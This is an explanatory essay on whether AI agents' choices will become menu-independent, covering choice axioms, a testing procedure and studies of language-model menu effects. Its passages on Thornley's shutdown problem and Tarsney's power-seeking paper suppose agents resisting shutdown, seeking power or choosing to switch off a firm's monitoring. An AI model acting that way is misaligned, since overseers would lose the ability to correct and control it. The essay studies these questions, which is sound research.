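# Will training and competition make AI agents' choices independent of the menu?

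## What menu-independent choice is and what the forecast says

An agent's choices are menu-independent when the agent ranks any two options the same way whatever else is on offer. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied this property for decades, mostly as a test of whether a person's choices could come from one stable set of preferences. It is now also used in AI safety, where some arguments that AI agents will seek power or resist shutdown assume that the agents choose this way. A common forecast is that agents will come to choose this way as they grow more capable, are trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and compete for customers.

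Suppose an AI agent buys cloud computing for a firm. Offered a cheap plan A and a fast plan B, it buys A. Then a supplier adds plan C, which is slightly slower and slightly more expensive than B, and the agent buys B. A and B haven't changed, and the agent has no use for C. An agent's menu, or option set, is the set of options open to it at one decision. The switch from A to B is a menu effect, which means that adding or removing a third option changes how the agent chooses between the other two.

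### Three conditions on choice

Decision theorists describe such an agent by a choice function, a rule that takes any menu and returns the options on it that the agent is willing to choose. The rule must return at least one option, and it may return several if the agent would accept any of them. Writing *ch* for the function, the purchasing agent has ch({A, B}) = {A} and ch({A, B, C}) = {B}. Three conditions bear on the case, all of them defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

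- Contraction consistency, also called condition alpha after the economist Amartya Sen: if the agent chooses an option from a large menu, it also chooses that option from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Sen's condition beta, which runs the other way, from small menus to large: if the agent is willing to choose either x or y from a small menu, then on any larger menu that includes the small one it chooses both or neither.
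- The weak axiom of revealed preference: if the agent chooses x from some menu that contains y, then it never chooses y from a menu that contains x without being willing to choose x as well.

The purchasing agent breaks contraction consistency. It chooses B from the three plans, so it should choose B from {A, B}, and it chooses A. It satisfies beta, but only because beta has nothing to apply to: the condition needs a small menu with two acceptable options, and on {A, B} the agent accepts one. It breaks the weak axiom, having taken A over B on one menu and B over A on another. Sen proved in 1971 that the weak axiom is equivalent to alpha and beta together, so here the whole failure lies with alpha. (The encyclopedia has a case of the same shape, a guest who would stay for tea rather than go home, but who leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The entry counts this as a breach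 of both alpha and beta. By its own definition of beta that is a slip.)

For an agent that always chooses exactly one option, contraction consistency and the weak axiom are equivalent. The condition matters because such an agent satisfies it if and only if there is a single ranking whose top available option it picks from every menu, as Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. They also point out that if an agent violates the condition, whoever arranges the questions has some control over what it chooses. For example, the purchasing agent buys B when asked to choose among A, B and C, but buys A if it is first asked whether it wants C, declines, and then chooses between A and B.

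An agent can follow a fixed procedure and still make choices that depend on the menu. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first discards any resort that another resort beats on both stars and price, and then applies a more complicated rule to what is left. Suppose that rule favours A over B and B over C, while C has more stars than A at a lower price. The traveller picks A from {A, B}. When all three are available, C eliminates A and the traveller picks B over C. No single ranking of the resorts produces both choices.

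It is also disputable whether a reversal is a fault. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without looking outside the choices, to objectives, values or norms. For example, a polite dinner guest leaves an apple when it is the last fruit in the basket, but takes it when there is also an orange. This violates contraction consistency if the options are described as "apple" and "nothing", but not if the apple is described as "the last piece of fruit" when it is alone. That redescription is fair, but unlimited redescription would make any behaviour count as menu-independent. So the forecast has content only if the forecaster fixes in advance how the options are described, such as by price and speed for the cloud plans.

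Beta matters especially for agents with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. Suppose an agent leaves A and B unranked and accepts any option that nothing else on the menu beats. From {A, B}, it accepts either. If we add plan D, which beats B and which the agent does not rank against A, it accepts A or D but no longer B. This violates beta but not alpha, even though the agent's preferences have not changed. In general, choosing this way satisfies alpha as long as the preferences contain no cycles, but satisfies beta only if they are also complete and transitive.

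### Choice with probabilities

People do not always choose the same way twice, and nor do language models, so the conditions need a version for probabilities. The standard one comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Give each option i a positive value v(i) that does not depend on the menu. Then the probability of choosing i is its share of the total:

P(i) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over every option j on the menu)

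Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the sum and leaves v(A)/v(B). If A has a value of 3 and B has a value of 2, the agent picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. Adding C with a value of 5 changes the shares to 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% for C, but A is still 1.5 times as likely as B. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of that ratio, are about 0.41 nats on both menus. This constancy is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

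A language model turns scores into token probabilities by a formula of the same form, with the exponential of each score in place of v. Its choices can still violate IIA, because the model computes the scores from a prompt that lists the whole menu, so adding an option can change the other options' scores.

The term "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) has several meanings. Rubinstein and Salant use it for contraction consistency. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (2018) uses it for a weaker probabilistic condition, that adding an option cannot reverse which of two others is more likely to be chosen. Here it means the constant ratio condition, that adding an option does not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two others. Regularity is a separate condition, which requires only that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one.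 As *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) points out, any violation of regularity also violates IIA, but IIA can be violated without violating regularity.

Experiments on people have turned up three well-known departures from Luce's rule.

The cloud-computing case is an example of the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect. A decoy is an added option that is clearly worse than one of the original options but not clearly worse than the other. *Attraction to similar options* (2020) gives the example of a cinema that sells a small tub of popcorn for $3 and a large one for $6.50, then adds a medium one for $7. The medium tub is smaller and more expensive than the large one, but bigger than the small one. Adding it moves buyers towards the large tub.

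In the compromise effect, the added option makes one of the originals the middle choice. *Deviations of rational choice* (2020) recounts an experiment in which Tversky and Simonson offered people cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. People choosing between the low and medium cameras picked each about half the time. When the high-end camera was added, about a quarter chose the low one, half the medium and a quarter the high. The ratio of medium to low went from 1:1 to 2:1, a shift of about 0.69 nats. Under Luce's rule, the high-end camera's quarter would have come equally from the other two, leaving each with three eighths.

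The similarity effect occurs when adding an option to a menu hurts the existing option it most resembles. *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* (2017) gives the example of a buyer who is equally likely to choose a good, expensive car or a poor, cheap one. Adding a second poor, cheap car draws choices mostly from the first, so the buyer becomes more likely to choose the expensive car than the original cheap one.

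Some of these effects are stronger evidence against a fixed ranking than others. Suppose half of all buyers rank the expensive car first and the other half like both cheap cars equally. Adding the second cheap car splits the second group, so the ratio of expensive to original cheap goes from 1:1 to 2:1. The totals violate IIA even though no buyer's ranking depends on the menu. The same can happen within a single AI agent if it follows one of several rankings at random on each run. No such mixture can violate regularity, because adding an option to a fixed ranking can never move an existing option into first place. The camera figures are consistent with regularity, since the medium camera's share stayed at about half. The decoy effect is stronger evidence against fixed rankings because it can violate regularity: Huber, Payne and Puto found that a decoy can raise the probability of choosing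 an existing option.

An agent can also show one of these effects without another. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) presents a model in which an agent averages each option's rank across several attributes, weighted by attention. The model produces the decoy effect but provably cannot produce the compromise effect. Training that removed one effect from an AI agent might well leave another in place.

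### The axiom in arguments about AI

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses menu-independence as a premise in proofs about when agents will interfere with their own off-switches. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls the premise Option Set Independence. It applies to lotteries, which are the agent's probability distributions over the whole courses of events that could follow its actions. If the agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y (prefers X or is indifferent) "conditional on some option set", then it weakly prefers X to Y "conditional on each option set". Thornley's example of a violation is an agent that weakly prefers X to Y when its options are {X, Y} but not when they are {X, Y, Z}. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the premise as "Menu-Independence" and adds the restriction to menus "containing X, Y", which Thornley leaves implicit. Thorstad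 mentions Sen's challenge to the principle but does not press it.

The axiom is about preferences, so it is weaker than menu-independent choice. Thornley assumes that an agent reliably avoids an action if it strictly prefers another available one, but assumes nothing about how it picks among the rest. The purchasing agent therefore breaks the axiom only if it strictly prefers A on the short menu or strictly prefers B on the long one. If it is indifferent between the plans and breaks ties by choosing whichever has a near neighbour on the menu, its choices change while its preferences stay the same. A small discount on A would reveal this indifference, because the agent would then buy A from both menus. The agent with incomplete preferences also satisfies the axiom, even though it breaks beta.

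*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) makes a stronger assumption. The paper is a formal study of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will have reason to pursue the same means, such as power. Tarsney models a situation as a decision tree, in which every choice leads to a smaller tree of further choices and chance events. An expected-utility maximizer values each subtree at the highest expected utility it could reach from there, and moves to the subtree with the highest value. It thus chooses by "a fixed ranking of subtrees", without regard to the alternatives beside them, the shape of the larger tree or its own past choices. The ranking still depends on the later choices that each option makes available, so a plan that the firm can cancel next month may rank above one that it can't.

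Tarsney's agent satisfies Thornley's axiom, Option Set Independence, but an agent can satisfy the axiom without being like Tarsney's. The axiom allows some pairs of options to be unranked, whereas Tarsney's agent ranks every option on a numerical scale.

### The forecast

Tarsney calls expected-utility maximization a substantive assumption. He is sceptical of one argument for it, that optimization will penalize and so eliminate agents open to sure losses. The forecast of menu-independent choice is narrower, since an agent could choose by a fixed ranking without maximizing expected utility. It consists of three claims, each about a different cause.

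1. *Capability.* More capable agents show smaller menu effects, because the effects come from poor comparison or limited attention. The evidence to look for is a trend across models that differ in ability and have similar training.
2. *Reinforcement learning.* Training on long tasks reduces menu effects, because an agent that switches with the menu does worse over many steps and earns less reward. Here the comparison is between one model before this training and the same model after it.
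3. *Economic selection.* Customers and competitors drive out agents whose menu effects lose money. This can happen without any single agent changing, as long as the consistent ones win more of the work.

Any one of these could be true while the other two are false. A more capable agent might learn more from the menu, as the tea-drinking guest did when he learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine. Selection could still favour menu-independent agents in markets where menus carry no such information.

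Each claim also comes in three strengths, and people who accept the forecast do not always specify which they mean.

The weakest version of the forecast is that *costly* menu effects will vanish. If A and B are worth exactly the same to the firm, an agent that picks between them based on what C is loses nothing, so this version does not predict that its behavior will change. Protection against manipulation over a series of decisions also does not guarantee the full set of conditions. *Rational choice*, a philosophy paper, proposes a standard on which any outcome an agent could reach through a sequence of decisions must be one it would have chosen directly from all the sequence's outcomes. The paper argues that anyone who fails this standard could be talked out of their own preferences, but the standard does not imply alpha or beta.

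Under a stronger version of the forecast, *all measurable* menu effects vanish, including those that do the agent no harm. This is a claim about test results, so its strength depends on how wide a range of menus the testers try and how small a shift in log-odds they can detect.

The strongest version of the forecast is that agents' choices will be menu-independent *even on menus they never met in training*. An agent might rank cloud plans consistently through thousands of purchases and then face a menu on which one option is to switch off the firm's monitoring. Its record on cloud plans is evidence of what it will do there only if it learned a general way of choosing, rather than good habits for one kind of menu. Arguments about power-seeking depend mostly on this version, because they concern menus that training will seldom have included.

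## How to test an AI agent for menu effects

A test for menu effects compares how an agent chooses between two options with and without a third on the menu. The comparison is meaningful only if the original two remain the same options when the third is added. Whether they do depends partly on how the tester describes them, so the tester has to describe them before measuring anything.

### Deciding what counts as the same option

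In 1957, Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa imagined a diner who is offered steak or fish and orders fish, then switches to steak when the waiter tells him that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. He doesn't want snails, but in his experience only good restaurants serve them, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak.

His choices break contraction consistency, and so do those of Sen's two guests. One guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, and the other goes home when the host offers cocaine as well as tea. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that these cases have different causes. The diner and the tea guest learn something from the menu, about the kitchen or about the host. The apple guest learns nothing from it, but follows a rule of manners that can't be stated without mentioning what else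 is in the bowl.

A tester has to treat information in the menu and rules about the menu differently. If an agent reacts to information in the menu, the tester can supply the same information with both menus and see whether the effect goes away. A rule about the menu still applies however much the agent knows. For example, the purchasing agent that buys plan A from {A, B}, but buys plan B when the slower, more expensive plan C is added, may have been told by the firm never to buy the most expensive plan available. That rule excludes B from the short menu and C from the long one. The agent's choices count as a reversal if the tester describes the plans only by price and speed, but not if the description also includes whether a plan is the most expensive on offer.

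A tester could go further and describe every option as "this option, from this menu". "Plan A from {A, B}" and "plan A from {A, B, C}" would then be different options, and no option would appear on two menus. Contraction consistency applies only when one menu contains another, which never happens under this description, so violating it becomes logically impossible, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues note. The forecast of menu-independent choice would then be true of every agent, even one that chose at random.

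They propose a middle course, in which the tester decides in advance, for each option, which menus offer the same thing and which offer something relevantly different. Putting all the menus in one group gives the ordinary condition, while giving each menu its own group gives a condition that any choices would satisfy. They also prove that an agent that is consistent under the plain description is consistent under any finer one, though the reverse is not always true. Refining the description can therefore make an agent look more consistent but never less, so a tester who refines it after seeing the results biases the test towards the forecast.

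A tester still has to decide which differences are relevant. The philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can defend this circle by saying that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Broome worries that anyone could defend any circle of preferences this way. He suggests counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) presents this alongside Broome's other suggestion, which is to allow any description of the outcomes but require indifference between two outcomes when the difference gives no rational ground for a preference.

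Broome's test would accept "the most expensive plan on offer" for an agent whose employer has forbidden it to choose that plan, and reject "plan A on a menu of three". But the test depends heavily on what "rational" means. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, observe that a rational preference could be one that merely fits the agent's other preferences, or one that is itself justified. On the second reading, the tester would have to argue about whether politeness is worthwhile. They also endorse James Dreier's objection that a tester can invent a respectable reason for almost any reversal, and that this reason may have nothing to do with why the agent chose as it did.

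Dreier would instead ask whether Maurice cares about the difference, for instance by having him compare "home, when Rome was the alternative" directly with mountaineering. Mamou answers with Mauricette, whose choices form the same cycle, but because visiting Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. Her defence seems as good as Maurice's, yet Dreier's comparison would miss it because the option that changes for her is Rome. Baccelli and Mongin still think that the agent's actual preferences are the best of these standards, and that Broome's can replace them where the reason is obvious and evidence is hard to collect.

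A tester can try an AI agent on hundreds of new menus, so a proposed redescription should have to predict what the agent will choose from them. If the purchasing agent switched to B because B was no longer the most expensive plan, it should refuse B again when C is slightly cheaper than B. If it buys B anyway, avoiding the most expensive plan was not its reason for switching. Requiring predictions also partly answers one of Baccelli and Mongin's complaints about redescription, that it saves an axiom only by leaving it no cases to apply to.

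### Controlling for information

*Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, an online discussion, gives an example of an option that carries information about another option. Bet A pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2. Bet B pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in the digit 1. Someone who can't factorise the number gives B about a one in four chance at best, which makes it worth at most about £7.50, so they take A. Then bet C is added, which pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. The equation is true, and even someone who only thinks it's likely to be true should now switch to B, because B pays more than C and wins whenever C does.

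A commenter there proposes showing the agent all three options first and varying only which of them it can choose. For the cloud plans, both versions of the prompt would describe A, B and C, but one would mark C as sold out.

This control doesn't remove the information an agent gets from the offer itself. The diner learns a lot from the fact that this kitchen serves snails, but nothing from the fact that they exist. To remove that kind of information, the tester has to explain how the menu came about, for example that a program drew the plans at random from a fixed catalogue, and the agent has to believe it. An effect that survives the control doesn't come from the information in C's description. An effect that disappears may have come from that information, or it may be a real menu effect that the control hid, because an option the agent can see but not take may still sway it.

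Sometimes the added option changes what the others mean. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which put questions from the World Values Survey to language models, illustrates a violation of IIA with a question about how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The log odds between the two answers would then shift by about 0.88 nats, even though the removed answer had very little probability. But "not very important" is the lowest answer on the shorter scale and the second lowest on the longer one, so it is debatable whether it is the same answer on both.

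### The procedure

With the description settled, the test itself goes as follows.

1. Choose a base pair, A and B, and record how the agent chooses between them with nothing else on offer.
2. Add C, leaving the wording of A and B untouched. Different kinds of C test for different effects: a decoy slightly worse than B, a near copy of B, an option extreme enough to put B in the middle, or something nobody would pick.
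3. Run every ordering of the list. There are two for a pair and six for three options.
4. Make identical calls more than once, because the differences between them measure the noise.
5. Analyse near-ties separately. A shift of 0.3 nats takes an option from 50% to 57%, but from 99% only to 99.3%, so lopsided pairs can hide an effect. The tester should pick the near-ties from a separate run, since some pairs look tied by luck and will drift apart when measured again.
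6. Repeat the comparison with the information controls in place.

The natural measure is the change in log-odds. Write L for the log-odds of A over B, so that the shift is

ΔL = L on {A, B, C} − L on {A, B}

Noise inflates this figure, because two noisy measurements differ even when nothing has changed. The fix is to run each menu twice. Let *n* be the difference between the two runs of the short menu and *m* the difference between the two runs of the long one. The tester then computes, for each pair of options,

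y = ΔL² − (n² + m²)/2

This works if each measurement is the true value plus independent noise. On average, ΔL² then equals the square of the true shift plus the noise variances of the two menus. Two runs of the same menu differ only by noise, so the square of their difference averages twice that menu's variance. Half of n² + m² therefore averages the sum of the two variances. Subtracting it from ΔL² leaves, on average, the square of the true shift, even if one menu is noisier. The tester averages y over many pairs and takes the square root to get a root-mean-square (RMS) shift.

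Many agents return only a choice, without probabilities, so the tester has to estimate L by counting choices. Detecting a shift of 0.2 nats with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes roughly 1,600 choices of A or B on each menu for a single pair that the agent splits evenly. Pooling many pairs reduces the number needed for each.

### The Jev study

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran most of this procedure in October 2026 for *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They registered five hypotheses and froze the items and analysis code before taking any measurements, then made 299,463 calls for about $7.

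Jev sorted customers' messages by intent, using two standard datasets with 77 and 150 labels, and news stories into four topics. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev favoured most in a preliminary run. The main analysis covers the 647 of 2,500 texts on which both labels received at least 5% in that run. This threshold is a loose definition of a near-tie, but it excludes texts on which B received little or nothing.

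They then added one of five kinds of label: one from an unrelated subject, a random one from the same dataset, one similar to A, one similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. On the two intent datasets, every kind shifted the odds between A and B by more than noise could explain, with RMS shifts of 0.20 to 0.52 nats against noise of 0.15 to 0.17. The paraphrase had the largest effect. The unrelated label had one of the smallest, but it still shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats even though Jev gave it at most 0.1% of the probability.

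If the unrelated label C takes 0.1 percentage points, all from an option that had 30%, the log-odds between A and B move by only about 0.003 nats. Even a shift of 0.2 nats therefore means that adding C raised the probability of A or B, which cannot happen if choices come from a mixture of fixed rankings. It violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Rajput and colleagues leave a direct test of regularity to future work, but their figures already imply that Jev violates it on some texts.

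The unrelated label moved the odds towards the correct answer by only 0.046 nats on average, because it raised them on some texts and lowered them on others. A tester who reported only the average would have missed nearly all of the effect. The shift had a clearer direction when the new label resembled B. That label drew probability away from B and moved the odds towards A by 0.10 nats, which is the similarity effect. Rajput and colleagues say that this rules out attraction, but a decoy in the usual sense is clearly worse than the option it resembles, and they did not test such dominated options.

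Jev's top answer was much more stable than its odds. On the dataset with 77 labels, adding one label that was not a paraphrase changed the top answer on 5% to 6% of texts in at least one of two orders. Between identical calls, the top answer changed on about 1% of texts. Among texts where both labels were in contention, adding a label changed the top answer on 14% to 16%.

The shifts grew with the length of the list. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list with unrelated labels, the RMS shift was 0.26 nats with 4 options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. Padding with labels from the same dataset produced shifts of 0.26, 0.54 and 0.80. A shift of one nat would turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. The unrelated padding also lowered accuracy, from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. The extra text alone doesn't explain the shifts, since adding up to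 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed the probability of A by less than 0.001 on average.

### The clone test

The paraphrase lets us compare two theories of choice. Under Luce's rule, every option has a fixed value, so an exact copy of B has the same value as B and takes its share from both A and B. Under elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the chooser picks a feature at random, favoring weightier ones, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. If B and its copy have identical features and A shares none of them, picking one of A's features eliminates both B and the copy, and picking one of theirs eliminates A. Adding the copy therefore leaves A's chance of being chosen unchanged, and B splits its old share with the copy.

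Before the paraphrase of B was added, Jev gave A an average of 65.6% and B the other 34.4%. Under Luce's rule, adding it would lower A to 65.6 / (65.6 + 34.4 + 34.4), or 48.8%. Under elimination by aspects, A would stay at 65.6%, and B and its paraphrase would get 17.2% each.

| | Luce's rule | Elimination by aspects | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct label) | 48.8% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| B (wrong label) | 25.6% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
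| Paraphrase of B | 25.6% | 17.2% | 12.4% |
| Shift in log-odds, A against B | 0 | +0.69 | +0.37 |
| Shift in log-odds, A against B and paraphrase together | −0.69 | 0 | −0.11 |

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, because the copy either halves B's share or doubles the combined share of B and its copy relative to A. (Jev's shifts are averages over individual texts, so they differ slightly from shifts calculated from the table's percentages.) Neither theory fits, because adding the paraphrase left A's share mostly intact, as under elimination by aspects, but the paraphrase got only about a third of its combined share with B instead of an even half. A paraphrase isn't an exact copy, so some of the gap may come from wording that Jev found less apt.

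The two theories also have different implications for the forecast. In elimination by aspects, the weights are fixed, and the ratio of A choices to B choices changes only because similar options compete with each other. An agent that chose this way would fail an IIA test even though the menu hadn't changed how much it values anything.

### What scoring options separately cost

Rajput and colleagues then asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each label, without showing it the others, and compared the probabilities of "yes". The ratio between A and B now moved by no more than 0.02 nats, whatever else they asked about. But picking the label with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than letting Jev choose from the list. With 128 options the gap was 15.6 points (69.3% correct against 84.9%). This may be because seeing the other labels helps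 the model work out what each one covers.

They also ran two other models as baselines. Kev-4B scores each option alone and then divides by the total, so it should come close to Luce's rule. Its odds moved by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats when they added an option, which shows that the test can return a figure near zero when there is almost no effect to find. The other baseline, a general-purpose language model called Qwen3.5-4B-Base, saw all the options in its prompt, and its odds moved by 0.70 to 1.10 nats.

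On contested texts with two options, Kev-4B was more accurate than Jev, at 74.7% against 72.9%. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, Kev-4B fell to 57.8% and Jev to 62.7%. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of scoring each option separately. The yes/no experiment is better evidence because it used one model and the same lists. At least in that model, menu-independent scores were always available but worked less well for the task.

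The tasks in this study all have right answers. Jev's probabilities are estimates of which label is correct, and Jev has no stake in the outcome. If the list carries no information about the text, an ideal classifier would satisfy IIA, because a longer list gives it no reason to change the odds between A and B. The study therefore shows that a model's estimates depend on the menu, but not that any agent's preferences do, and the arguments about power-seeking and shutdown are about preferences. The study also covers only one version of one model, which worked from short label names and did not make a sequence of decisions.

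### How a test can mislead

Order is easily mistaken for a menu effect. If the tester puts C at the top of the list, A and B both move down a place, and an agent that favours the top of the list will change its choices for that reason alone. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) shuffled the same twelve options 24 times and found that an open model called Laya changed its answer at least once on 31% of items. Jev's contested news stories showed a lean of 0.26 nats depending on which label came first, about as large as the effect of adding an option. Rajput and colleagues cancelled this lean by averaging over both orders of A and B. Position can also change the size of a real effect. A label similar to B moved the odds by 0.10 nats when it was at the end of the list and by 0.18 nats when it was at the start.

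When measurements are noisy, the typical mistake is to report the average size of the change. Even if Jev had no menu effects, its noise of about 0.16 nats would have produced an average absolute change of about 0.13 nats. Searching for the largest difference exaggerates the effect further. Khan and colleagues compared Laya's accuracy across the 24 places where the right answer could appear, and found gaps of 18 and 21 points between the best and worst places in the two versions they tested. Randomly shuffled data produced gaps of more than 20 points at least one time in twenty.

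Some apparent menu effects come from the scale used to measure them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) includes a short program that flags a violation of IIA whenever an added option changes another option's score by more than a set amount. That would flag an agent that follows Luce's rule, since any new option with a positive value lowers every other option's share. The test has to use ratios of shares instead, and those can also change if the software rescales the scores. Laya's software divides the model's raw scores by 1.91 when there are two options and by 0.5 when there are more than ten, which would nearly quadruple the log-odds even if the raw scores stayed the same. Khan and colleagues undid the rescaling before comparing menus, and the odds still shifted.

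The hardest mistake to avoid is reading a forced choice as a preference. An agent that must name a plan will do so even if it is indifferent between A and B or has no ranking of them. Adding "no preference" to the list doesn't solve this, because it changes the menu. A better check is to offer the small discount on each plan in turn. An indifferent agent will take whichever plan is discounted, and an agent that clearly prefers A will take A both times. If the agent's choice keeps varying regardless of which plan is discounted, it probably has no ranking of the two. A tester should run this check on both the short menu and the long one, since only a difference between the two results would count against Option Set Independence.

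## What tests of current AI systems have found

Researchers have tested whether language models choose consistently by adding or removing an option, shuffling the same options, or changing only the text around them, for example by calling one product a best seller. Only adding or removing an option measures menu effects directly. An agent that changes its answer when the options are shuffled isn't following one ranking of them either, but its bias towards the top of a list is a poor guide to what it would choose from a longer list.

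Most of the published work is about order and presentation. There are few tests that vary the menu, and most of them are small.

### Adding an option

The first tests copied the decoy experiments on people. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates, then added a decoy who was clearly worse than one candidate but not the other. The models became more likely to choose the candidate who was clearly better than the decoy. Adding a candidate worse than both made little difference. GPT-4 showed no decoy effect in the first experiment on mechanical engineers, but the position of the decoy matters a lot in experiments on people, so a null result from a single decoy is weak evidence that a model has no decoy effect.

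The widest test so far is by Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models to choose an investment portfolio, given only each one's expected return (2% to 18%) and its standard deviation (10% to 55%), and to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Seven were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, whose output probabilities they could read directly. The other five were commercial models, namely GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

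They then added an option C with a lower return and more risk than both A and B, whereas a usual decoy is clearly worse than only one of the other options. An agent with a fixed ranking would ignore C. The models could clearly recognise a bad portfolio, since every one of them favoured the better portfolio every time on separate two-option menus. But adding C still changed the log-odds between A and B.

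Buchanan and Foster score each shift ΔL as 2 / (1 + e^|ΔL|), which is 1 if the odds don't change and approaches 0 as the shift grows. Average scores among the open models ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. These scores imply an average shift of at least 0.16 nats for Llama and at least 2.7 nats for Gemma, which is enough to turn an even split into 94% against 6%. The GPT and Claude models scored between 0.30 and 0.59, but their scores are harder to interpret because Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the probabilities from 50 answers per menu. Sampling error alone would shift the estimated log odds of an evenly matched pair by a few tenths of a nat, and the score doesn't correct for this.

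Across the twelve models in one study, the correlation between position bias and menu effects is only about 0.24. The study nevertheless suggests that the two are closely related, because models that treat two identical portfolios unequally tend to score badly when a third option is added. Gemma 2 9B splits its choices between identical portfolios roughly 60 to 40 and has one of the larger menu effects, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite nearly always picks the same letter and has one of the smaller ones.

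PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a software package, covers decisions closer to those a firm would delegate. GPT-4o mini routed support tickets, triaged alerts, moderated content, screened job applicants and handled purchase requests. Each task had five possible actions, presented in every possible pair and in five of the ten possible triples. With random sampling turned off, the model reversed its choice between two actions 37 times on at most 1,250 three-action menus, or about 3%. Fifteen of the reversals were in job screening.

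In one of these, the model preferred a phone screen to putting the applicant on hold, but chose hold once rejection was also available. PrefGraph interprets this as the compromise effect, since hold is now the middle option. However, if the prompt listed the actions as reject, hold, phone screen, a tendency to pick the second item would produce both answers, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling the order. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) avoids this problem by replacing the third option instead of adding one, so the other two keep their places and the list stays the same length.

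Compromise also can't explain all the reversals. In content moderation, the model preferred removing a post to suspending the user. When it could also approve the post, removal became the middle option, but the model chose suspension.

Some menu effects may arise because a model has been asked to imitate people. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) used a language model to simulate drivers choosing between roads. When a road worse than one of the others was added, few simulated drivers chose it, but a larger share chose the road that was better than it. Human drivers might show this decoy effect, so a model asked to predict them should perhaps show it too. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would choose when it isn't simulating people.

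### Changing the order or the surroundings

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested how models' answers change when only the order of the options changes. They gave 1,700 exam questions, each with its options in eight different orders, to two versions of Jev, twelve models built to reproduce its behaviour, and six general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol. Reordering the options changed individual answers but barely affected accuracy. When the list was reversed, Jev 1.14 went from right to wrong on 113 questions, from wrong to right on 120, and from one wrong answer to another on 176. In total, its choice changed on 24% of questions, while its accuracy rose by 0.4 points. GPT-6.1-sol changed its choice on 10%.

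Random variation explains only part of this. When the same request was sent eight times, the twelve reproductions of Jev gave the same answer every time on 92% to 100% of questions. Across eight different orders, 23% to 64% of their initially correct answers changed to wrong ones at least once.

This study can't show whether longer menus make choices less stable. Some groups of questions have 4 options and others have 32, but the groups contain different questions, so a difference between them could come from the questions rather than the number of options.

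In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose between two comparable products open in separate tabs on a shopping website. Over more than 80,000 trials, they varied prices, ratings, order and short messages such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people chose between the same products. Order changed the people's probability of choosing a product by 4 percentage points, ratings by 5, price by 9.4 and the messages by 9.9. The largest effects on the models exceeded 90 points.

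Much of this is compatible with a fixed ranking. If a shopper always buys the cheaper of two equally rated products, swapping their prices changes the probability of choosing each one by 100 percentage points, yet the shopper's choices are menu-independent. Cherep and colleagues also found that the agents treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule, which also fits a fixed ranking. The order effects are better evidence of instability, as are the effects of messages that carry no information about the product, though a real shopper might reasonably learn something from "best seller".

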